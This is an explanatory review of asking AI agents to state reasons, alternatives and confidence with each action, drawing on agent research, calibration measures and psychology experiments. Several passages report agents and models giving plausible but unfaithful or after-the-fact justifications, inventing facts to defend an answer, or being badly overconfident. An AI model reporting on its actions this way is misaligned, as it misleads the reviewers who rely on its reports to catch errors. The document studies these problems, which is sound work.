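# Asking AI agents to state reasons, alternatives and uncertainties for each action: effects on decisions and on the reliability of what they report

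## What the agent is asked to report at each step

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a search or a click, and reading the result. Developers can instruct an agent to accompany every action with a short report on why it is taking the action, which alternatives it considered and what it is unsure of. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for a black leather card holder that costs under $40 and fits twelve cards. When the agent clicks "Buy Now" on a product page, it must also state why the product suits the request, what else it could have done, and what it does not know, such as how many cards the holder takes. The report might improve the purchase, help someone notice a bad one, or accurately describe how the agent came to click, but it might also read well without doing any of these things.

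### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central cycle of such systems, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. A surrounding program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message. One round of observing, acting and receiving a result is a step, and all the steps in one attempt at a task make up a run (papers often say "trajectory").

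At each step, the model receives only what the harness sends it, so a report that the agent writes at step 3 can affect step 4 only if the harness includes it in the new prompt. The prompt also grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, so a paragraph of explanation for each call would take up a lot of space.

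### The wording of the request

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) gives the instruction that asks for the full report, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reuses it. Both papers use it on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's description. In Matsnev's version, the agent can search for keywords, click a button or link, or ask the customer for clarification. It writes its reasoning, then its action, then the report, each between labelled tags so that a program can extract it.

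The instruction comes at the end of the prompt at every step. After its action the agent must give a confidence level between 0.0 and 1.0 and an explanation of that level. The explanation has to cover what makes the agent confident, what concerns it has, what information might be missing or unclear, and what alternative actions it considered. An empty explanation is not acceptable. For the card holder, a report might read as follows:

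> Action: click "Buy Now".
>
> Confidence: 0.7
>
> Explanation: The item is listed as black leather at $34, so colour, material and budget all fit. I'm not sure it holds the twelve cards the customer asked for, because the page has photographs but doesn't give a capacity. I considered going back to the second search result, which is also black leather, is listed with fourteen slots and costs $39. I also considered checking the reviews for mentions of how many cards fit.

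Zhang and colleagues give an example from a simulated household in which an agent must examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent states a confidence of 0.65 and explains that it can see the bowl but not the lamp, which may be in a closed container or elsewhere in the room.

The wording is imprecise in places. The agent has to say what makes it confident, which is slightly different from why it chose the action, and it can explain one without the other. It also has to list the alternatives it "considered", although a model can easily list alternatives that played no part in its choice. The wording doesn't define what the confidence is about, either. Matsnev interprets the number as confidence that the action moves the task towards completion, but a model could equally report its confidence that the button exists, or that the customer will be happy.

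### Variations on the practice

In the sample report, the agent names a product that meets every condition but buys the other one. The format allows this because the model writes its action before the alternatives. A developer can reverse the order. Matsnev's own method adds a report before the action, in which the agent rates how underspecified the customer's goal is. A rating of 0 means the request settles every detail, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice on which the customer probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. The usual confidence score and explanation still follow the action.

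A report that the agent writes after its action can still arrive in time to stop it, because the harness has not yet carried the action out. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' system, when the stated confidence falls below a threshold (0.85 by default), the harness holds the action back, shows the agent its own explanation and tells it to respond again in a way that addresses the concerns. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three placements of a bare confidence score: in the last field of the tool request, in a tag just before the request, and in a separate query to the model after the step. A separate query doesn't change the agent's instructions, but it requires an extra call each time.

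The harness must then either discard the report after each step or keep it in the agent's history. Matsnev tested both with the same request. The first setup is ReAct, a standard format in which agents write reasoning before they act, with the report added. The agent's reasoning and actions stay in its history, but the harness deletes the score and explanation after each step. In the second, which Zhang and colleagues call Uncertainty-Aware Memory, the score and explanation stay too, so at step 10 the agent can read the doubts it stated at step 4. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the score but not the explanation.

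A program can compare a number with a threshold or sort runs by it, but a single number combines different kinds of doubt. In Matsnev's example, a customer writes "find me a shirt" without giving a size or colour. Low confidence might mean that the store has many similar shirts, in which case the agent should proceed with care, or that the request is too vague, in which case it should ask. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that even a well-calibrated probability is of little use to a reader who cannot tell whether it concerns the facts, the risk of the action or the soundness of the plan. Li and colleagues, for example, used one prompt to ask how likely the next search was to return useful information and another to ask how likely the current path was to end in the correct answer. In free text, the agent can specify which doubt it means, but a program cannot sort text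 as easily, and somebody has to read it.

Developers also don't have to ask at every step. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for an estimate of success before a coding task began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after the work was complete. They asked a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. Results from this arrangement may not hold for an agent that reports on its own actions, or the reverse.

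### Requested reports and reasoning traces

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer or act, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. In the WebShop format, the trace is part of the prompt from which the model generates its action. Models write the requested report only because an instruction called for it. The trace and the report often sound alike, and the distinction isn't always clear. For example, Matsnev's rating of the customer's request comes after the trace and before the action, and a model instructed to report its doubts may also start discussing them in the trace.

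Access to requested reports and reasoning traces can also differ. Codex stores a piece of reasoning as a separate item. In Bolin's example, this item consists of a short readable summary and an encrypted remainder that goes back to the model at the next step. Someone who examines such a run can read a requested report in full, but only a summary of the trace.

### Better decisions, error detection and a truthful record

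People want these reports for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues want better decisions, so they use the agent's stated doubt to guide what it does next. Kaddour and colleagues want to detect errors. If an agent's estimates were reliable, a company could accept the code changes that scored high and send those that scored low to a human or automated reviewer. A bank or a regulator may want a truthful record to consult months later, when a decision has gone wrong.

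*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a record of an agent's decision in which little depends on the agent's own report. Its example is a fictional trading agent that reads a falsified headline about an upgrade of NVIDIA stock, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares. The record of the order includes the headline with its source and arrival time, the stored belief, the version and settings of the model, the approval for the trade, the broker's confirmation, and the result of running the decision again on the same inputs. Only the rationale and the stated confidence depend on the agent's own report, and the paper classes these as "a claim to test, not a record". *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly treats self-reported reasons and confidence as necessary but insufficient evidence. It recommends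 tying them to evidence from outside the agent, such as a program's check that the action respected a constraint, or data on how well the agent's past confidence matched its results.

Asking for a report can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A confidence of 0.3 might rightly prompt a reviewer to check the choice of card holder, even if the agent invented its reasons. Listing alternatives might lead the agent to choose the $39 holder without revealing why it had favoured the $34 one. Or the agent might truthfully report that it picked the product because it came first in the search results, but the customer would still have a holder of unknown capacity.

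### Faithful and plausible reports

A report is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the action, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued early on that researchers should keep such criteria apart and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. For example, if price and position in the search results both influenced the choice of card holder, a report that mentions only price is partly faithful.

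How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning in it. They also stress that plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness, because a convincing explanation makes a wrong output harder to recognise. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, if the model accurately describes how it reached that answer.

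Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a further criterion, actionability, meaning that an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. Their position is a little unstable, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation but also recommend treating explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. An argument can be good even if it didn't influence whoever gives it. The tension eases if we separate two kinds of claim in a report. Anyone can check "The page gives no number of cards" by looking at the page, but not "I chose this product for its price", which is about the agent's decision. Faithfulness concerns claims about the decision, so a reviewer can make good use of the remark about the missing number even if it had no influence on the click.

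### Calibration and ranking

Stated confidence needs tests of its own. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success: of all the runs in which an agent states 0.8, about 80% should succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in its group:

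ECE = Σ (runs in group ÷ all runs) × |success rate − average confidence|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. The AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranked above every failure.

Suppose the shopping agent completes ten runs, with these results:

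| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The agent's average confidence is 0.81, but it succeeds in only four runs out of ten. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.70, or about 0.41, which is very poor. The AUROC compares each of the four successes with each of the six failures, which makes 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 18 pairs, the failure in one, and five are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (18 + 2.5) ÷ 24, or about 0.85. So the agent is badly overconfident but still ranks its runs well. A reviewer with time to inspect three purchases should pick the three at 0.7, all of which failed, but would be wrong to read 0.7 as a 70% chance of success.

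Someone who knows the outcomes can reduce the ECE on these ten runs to zero afterwards by replacing scores of 0.9 with 0.75, 0.8 with 0.33 and 0.7 with 0. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because the order of the runs does not change. An agent that stated 0.4 for every run would also be perfectly calibrated here, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its scores would not help a reviewer choose which runs to inspect.

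When an agent reports its confidence at every step, a run has many confidence scores but only one outcome, so researchers must choose how to reduce the scores to one. Zhang and colleagues use the last score, the average or the lowest. For a run with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, these give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the choice can determine whether a run looks safe. Li and colleagues used the last score when they tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions. They found much the same combination as in the table, with an average AUROC of 0.85, a mean confidence of 65% and an ECE of 0.34.

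## How such a request could change an action or help a reviewer

A language model generates text in order, and each new word depends on the text before it. For an agent, that text includes the instructions, the results of earlier steps and whatever it has already written in the current one. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, express this in symbols. At step t, the agent draws its decision yₜ from the distribution

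p(yₜ | oₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, …, o₁, y₁, x)

where x is the task, the other y's are earlier decisions and the o's are the results that came back. Everything after the bar can influence the decision. A report can therefore affect the purchase of the card holder only if the report itself, or the instruction to write it, is already in the text when the model generates the click.

### Reports before the action

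An agent that has to state its doubts first chooses its next click based partly on what it has just written. If that text includes "the page doesn't give a capacity", the agent may be more likely to search again. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly written reasoning can steer a choice. Their agent, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a grid, pick up a key and unlock a door. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written for one decision, pasted it into the prompt for another and forced an immediate choice. The model gave the move that matched the pasted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that position only 0.13 to 0.17. The researchers could also switch the model's preference by adding one sentence that said its second-favourite move was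 correct. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above.

An agent's own list of doubts is a milder intervention than a sentence that names the correct move, and it can also come too late to change the action. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and forced a choice each time, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions the model also announced its choice in words, and its preference almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text). So a report written after a long reasoning trace but before the action will often come after the choice has settled. A correct statement also does not guarantee a sensible action. In three cases the model tried to move in a direction blocked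 by a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall was in the way.

Changing an action doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt the same and changed only whether the explanation or the answer came first. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to decide which of two images matched a caption. Writing the explanation first raised accuracy from 42.5% to 71.5% on one set of captions and lowered it from 82.5% to 55.5% on the other. Many answers changed, but average accuracy across the two sets rose only from 62.5% to 63.5%.

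### Reports after the action

A report written after an action can change that action only if the harness holds it back and asks the agent again, so that the report precedes the second attempt. The report can also change later actions if the harness keeps it in the history. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that has recorded a doubt to gather more information before it commits to a choice. For example, if the agent puts the card holder in the basket and notes that it doesn't know the capacity, it may read the reviews before it pays.

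If the harness discards the report, only the instruction can have an effect. The instruction is in the prompt before the model writes anything, so the model generates both its reasoning and its action from text that already asks for concerns and alternatives. This can be called anticipation, although the model doesn't have to plan its report in advance. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) argues for such an effect. Its models had to select evidence and explain it in a given language, and they chose largely the same evidence whether the explanation came before or after the evidence. The paper concludes that the language instruction affects the whole output, but the evidence would also stay the same if the instruction had no effect on the selection.

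A comparison with answers given without a request for an explanation is more informative. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put 90 sets of questions about affordable housing to three models, in three formats. The table gives the share of answers that matched those the same model gave without an explanation.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
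|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

In the middle column, the explanation comes too late to affect the choice, so any change must come from the instruction or from random variation between runs. Qwen and Gemma hardly changed their answers. Phi changed about a fifth of its answers. The request for a later explanation may have caused this, or Phi may often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

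### How the request could make decisions worse

Writing a report can divert effort from the task. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. Short explanations often improved the choices of conversational models, while longer ones often reduced the gain. Several models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5.1, hardly changed. Order can also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured reasoning method lost its benefit when the prompt required the conclusion first. An agent avoids this problem if it writes a reasoning trace before its action, but not if the developer replaces that trace with a later report. Liang and colleagues found that models broke the required output format more often when they explained first, which can leave the harness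 unable to read the action and carry it out.

A stated reason can also commit the agent to a mistake. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid the first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, showed Qwen3.5-27B its earlier reasoning as well as its answer. When the model had been wrong, a short note with the correct answer fixed 80% of the errors if the earlier reasoning was absent and 23% if it was present. The earlier reasoning also protected correct answers, since a short wrong note overturned 28% of them without it and about 2% with it. An agent that reads "I chose this product for its price" at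 every later step may likewise hold on to a good choice or a bad one. But agents usually keep their reasoning and actions in the history anyway, so a stored report may add little to this effect.

Doubt can also lead an agent to abandon a correct choice. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly too low for it to proceed. When the harness told it to reconsider, it raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, looked in a drawer and ran out of steps. Across 140 household tasks, their full system solved 20 that the ordinary agent had failed and failed five that the ordinary agent had solved. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those five failures to this kind of overcorrection. In some failed runs, an agent with low confidence reconsidered, produced a convincing but wrong solution and became very confident in it.

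Reports also cost money and take time. If each report is 150 tokens long and a run has 50 steps, the agent writes 7,500 extra tokens. If the harness keeps every report, the model also processes the first one again 49 times, the second 48 times and so on, which adds 150 × 1,225, or about 184,000, input tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated input. Acting on the reports adds to the cost. When Zhang and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 for agents with a short history, the number of model calls rose from 1,815 to 4,149.

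### Why a late report tends to defend the action

After the agent has written "click Buy Now", the model has to continue a text in which someone has made a choice and must explain it. People usually give reasons in favour of a choice they have made, and a model trained on human writing is likely to do the same. If the agent had clicked on the $39 holder instead, it would probably have explained just as fluently why fourteen slots were worth the extra money. If this argument is right, the action determines the reasons in the report, whatever led the agent to take it.

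Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied models with up to 9 billion parameters. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, they could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite answer. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined 3,578 justifications that models gave after changing an answer for the worse. Most were after-the-fact arguments about the content of the question.

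The argument is weaker where the model has to work something out in writing. On logic problems, Cox and colleagues were much less able to predict the answer in advance, and written reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. This is evidence that choices don't always settle early, but because the reasoning came before the answer, it is little evidence about reports written afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) provides more direct counterevidence. When automated judges predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, seeing the model's explanation made them less likely to assume that it would repeat its first answer. The effect was greatest when the first answer was wrong. An explanation that only defended the first answer should have had the opposite effect.

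A researcher could test the argument that agents simply defend whatever action precedes the report by secretly replacing a chosen action with a worse one and then asking for the report. The argument would be weakened if the agent objected to the substitute, or if agents raised serious concerns more often after wrong steps than after right ones. Listing concerns proves little by itself, because the instruction requires the agent to list them, and an agent could note at every step that the colour may differ from the photograph.

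### When a stated doubt helps a reviewer

Suppose two agents each take 100 steps and get 10 wrong, and a reviewer checks only the steps where the agent reports serious doubt. The first agent reports such doubt on 6 of its 10 wrong steps and 9 of its 90 right ones. The second reports it on 30% of both its wrong and its right steps.

| | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | All flagged | Share of flagged steps that are wrong |
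|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt differs | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 15 | 40% |
| Doubt is the same | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 30 | 10% |

With the first agent, the reviewer checks 15 steps and finds 6 errors. With the second, the reviewer checks 30 steps and finds 3 errors, as many as one would expect from 30 steps picked at random. In general,

wrong ÷ right among flagged steps = (wrong ÷ right among all steps) × (share of wrong steps flagged ÷ share of right steps flagged)

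For the first agent, the odds are 10/90 × 0.6/0.1, or 6/9. For the second agent, the last factor is 1, so its reports don't change the reviewer's estimate. Reports help the reviewer only if they differ between right and wrong steps.

The result also depends on how common errors are. If the first agent made only 10 errors in 1,000 steps and voiced doubt at the same rates, it would flag 6 wrong steps and 99 right ones. Fewer than 6% of its flags would point to an error, and a reviewer might reasonably stop reading them.

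Eloquent reports can be uninformative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which text a teenager had written, then explained their reasoning after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in one of the main tests.

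Agents often have grounds for doubt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Asking agents to state what is unclear might bring some of this evidence to attention. However, the study covers only failed runs, so we can't infer from it how often the same request would raise false alarms in successful ones.

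### Small error rates over many steps

Checking every step seems worthwhile because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. For 20 steps at 95% accuracy each, that chance is about 36%. It would be 54% at 97% accuracy and 29% at 94%. So a request that slightly helps or harms each step could have a large effect on the whole run.

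The flagging example shows how the gains and losses from reconsidering could balance. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of steps, voices doubt on 60% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones, and reconsiders whenever it voices doubt. If it corrects every error it flags, its error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and its chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises to 67%. But it also needlessly reconsiders right steps, amounting to 9.5% of all steps. If it changes about a third of those to wrong ones, its error rate returns to about 5%.

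Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula pᵗ assumes that each step's accuracy is constant and independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents meet none of these conditions. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's history, it made more errors afterwards, although models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps in tasks that required tools. At that rate, the chance of completing 20 steps with no uncorrected error would be 44% instead of 36%.

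Dependence between errors can matter even more. Suppose 100 runs of 20 steps contain 100 wrong steps in total, so that accuracy is again 95%. If errors are independent, about 36 runs will have none. If one early misunderstanding tends to make half the steps in a run wrong, the same 100 errors might all fall in 10 runs and leave 90 without any. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes real outcomes in similar terms, with runs that go well or go badly wrong, and treats independent errors as a useful baseline that no one has confirmed. When errors cluster in this way, a report at the first wrong step is far more useful than later ones. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, long before anything visibly failed, which suggests that the first wrong step comes early.

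### What experiments should find

If this analysis is right, requesting a report before the action should change more actions than requesting one afterward. The difference should be smaller in models that already write long reasoning traces, because they often choose an action during that reasoning.

Keeping the report instead of discarding it cannot affect the first action, because the prompts for that action are identical. Any effect should appear from the second step onwards, and could help or harm depending on whether the stored doubts and reasons are sound. The full request is most likely to lower task success where most steps are easy, because the agent still has to write a report at every step but has few errors to correct.

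If reports written after the agent has chosen an action mainly defend it, stated confidence should exceed the success rate. That alone would be weak evidence, since an overconfident agent can still give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. Stronger evidence would be an AUROC near 0.5, meaning that confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance, or concerns that are equally common after right and wrong steps. Reviewers who read such reports should catch no more errors than reviewers who see only the actions, and may catch fewer if the defence convinces them.

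## Experiments on people asked for reasons and alternatives

Psychologists asked people to write down reasons, alternatives and confidence levels decades before developers asked agents to. Many of their experiments address the tendency to settle on an answer and then neglect anything that counts against it, which the request to agents is also meant to correct.

### Reasons against one's own answer

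Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and stated the probability, from 0.5 to 1.0, that it was right. They answered ten questions this way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question.

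On the ordinary questions, the 68 participants in the analysis were right 62.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 72.0%. When they listed reasons first, they were right 66.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.7%. Their overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, fell significantly. The rise in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points for both experiments.

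| What participants wrote | Ordinary questions | Questions with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason supporting their choice | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason contradicting their choice | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Giving a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Giving a contradicting reason significantly improved a separate calibration score, which is based on the squared gaps between stated probability and actual success rate. The fall in overconfidence shown in the table, however, could be due to chance. Giving one reason of each kind had no significant effect on either measure. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this condition the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. They then had 44 people write both reasons before choosing,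 and again found no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ask the agent both what makes it confident and what concerns it, so their instruction most resembles the last row. Asking for the single best reason against the action would be closer to a condition that worked, but people found the instruction in that condition hard to follow. Eleven participants wrote only or mostly supporting reasons when told to write contradicting ones.

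People's stated confidence also didn't reflect much of what they had written. In the first experiment, confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (0.66) but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). If agents behave the same way, a reviewer who sorts runs by confidence score could miss a serious objection in an agent's written explanation.

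### The opposite outcome and other outcomes

Giving people a specific task seems to achieve more than a general instruction to be careful. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments in *Considering the opposite*. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study equally sound if its results had pointed the other way. The second instruction reduced bias more, both in this experiment and in the other, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

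Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found this benefit in experts too. They studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

Explaining a single outcome can instead make people more confident in it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They then judged the event they had explained more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. This suggests that writing a justification could raise an agent's confidence. Koriat and colleagues found no such effect when people gave a supporting reason, perhaps because they had already chosen the answer and had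 its merits in mind.

Hirt and Markman asked some participants to explain one outcome and others to explain two. A second explanation reduced the bias even when the second outcome wasn't the direct opposite of the first. For example, after explaining why a pupil's grades might improve in a new class, someone could explain why they might stay the same rather than why they might fall. Participants also considered further possibilities that nobody had asked them to explain, rather than just averaging the two outcomes. The effect depended on how plausible they found the alternative, so an agent that names a serious rival to the card holder may gain more than one that lists "buy nothing" to fill the field.

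### Asking for ten alternatives

More alternatives might be worse than a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable all along. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most also learned who had won, although the researchers varied the winner. Some of these then listed two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how probable they would have thought the victory without knowing the result:

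| Condition | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48% |
| Told, no alternatives requested | 58% |
| Told, two alternatives requested | 54% |
| Told, ten alternatives requested | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives produced about nine and found the task much harder. The proposed explanation is that they took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. Listing two didn't clearly help either, since the difference between 54% and 58% could be due to chance.

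These results deserve little weight. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist reported odd statistical patterns in his work, and that journals retracted eight of his papers, including one on feelings of ease. The 2002 paper has not been retracted, but Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) found that all nine effects it examined from Sanna's papers on this subject were larger than one standard deviation, far above what is typical for such studies. Schwarz, a co-author, replied that he had not been present when the experiments were run but saw no reason to think the pattern wouldn't replicate.

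The wider literature is inconclusive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined results from 142 papers on judgements based on how easily examples come to mind. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication of successes could explain all 200 significant results, and that the only registered replication fits this view. The extra text that more alternatives require would be a better reason for a developer to limit their number.

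### Expecting to justify a decision

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. They concluded that only specialised forms of accountability make people think harder, and that harder thinking doesn't always improve the judgement. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that for accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

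The timing matters because people who have already taken a position have something to defend. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, found that uncommitted people tended to adopt the audience's view if they knew it, and considered more sides of the question if they didn't. People who had already committed spent most of their effort defending their position.

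An AI agent faces a mix of these conditions. It receives the instruction before its first action, when it has not yet committed to a course. But it may be able to tell from the prompt what the user wants to hear, and from the second step onwards it has earlier actions to defend.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) compared forecasters who were accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Explaining a forecast may therefore help the people who read the explanation more than the person who writes it.

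### Thinking aloud and explaining

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who worked in silence with people who spoke as they worked. Simply saying their thoughts aloud had almost no effect on people's performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining their thoughts and actions improved it. Both usually made people slower.

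This is the best evidence from people that asking for reasons can improve the work itself, but the benefit doesn't extend to every task. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The students who gave reasons may have favoured whichever jam was easiest to defend. A shopping agent that must justify each click could similarly favour products with features that are easy to cite.

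### Whether people know why they chose

These benefits don't require the stated reasons to be true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. More shoppers chose the pair on the far right (40%) than the pair on the far left (12%). Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what makes someone act, just as an outside observer would.

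Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested explanations more directly by secretly swapping what people had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of fifteen trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In many of the remaining cases they fluently explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the new face had, such as earrings. The equivalent test for an AI agent would be to secretly replace its action before asking for its report.

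Defenders of verbal reports accept many of these findings but dispute how widely they apply. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that experimenters often identify a cause by comparing groups, which no single participant can do. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what currently has their attention, but start guessing when asked about causes they never attended to. When Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, participants detected 80% of the swaps if an interviewer had helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. The way people are questioned therefore affects how accurate their reports are, and "what did you look at?" may get a more reliable answer than "why did you choose it?"

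### A professional procedure for listing alternatives

Intelligence analysts have a formal method for considering alternatives, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws up a table with a column for every reasonable hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then works across each row, marking whether the evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

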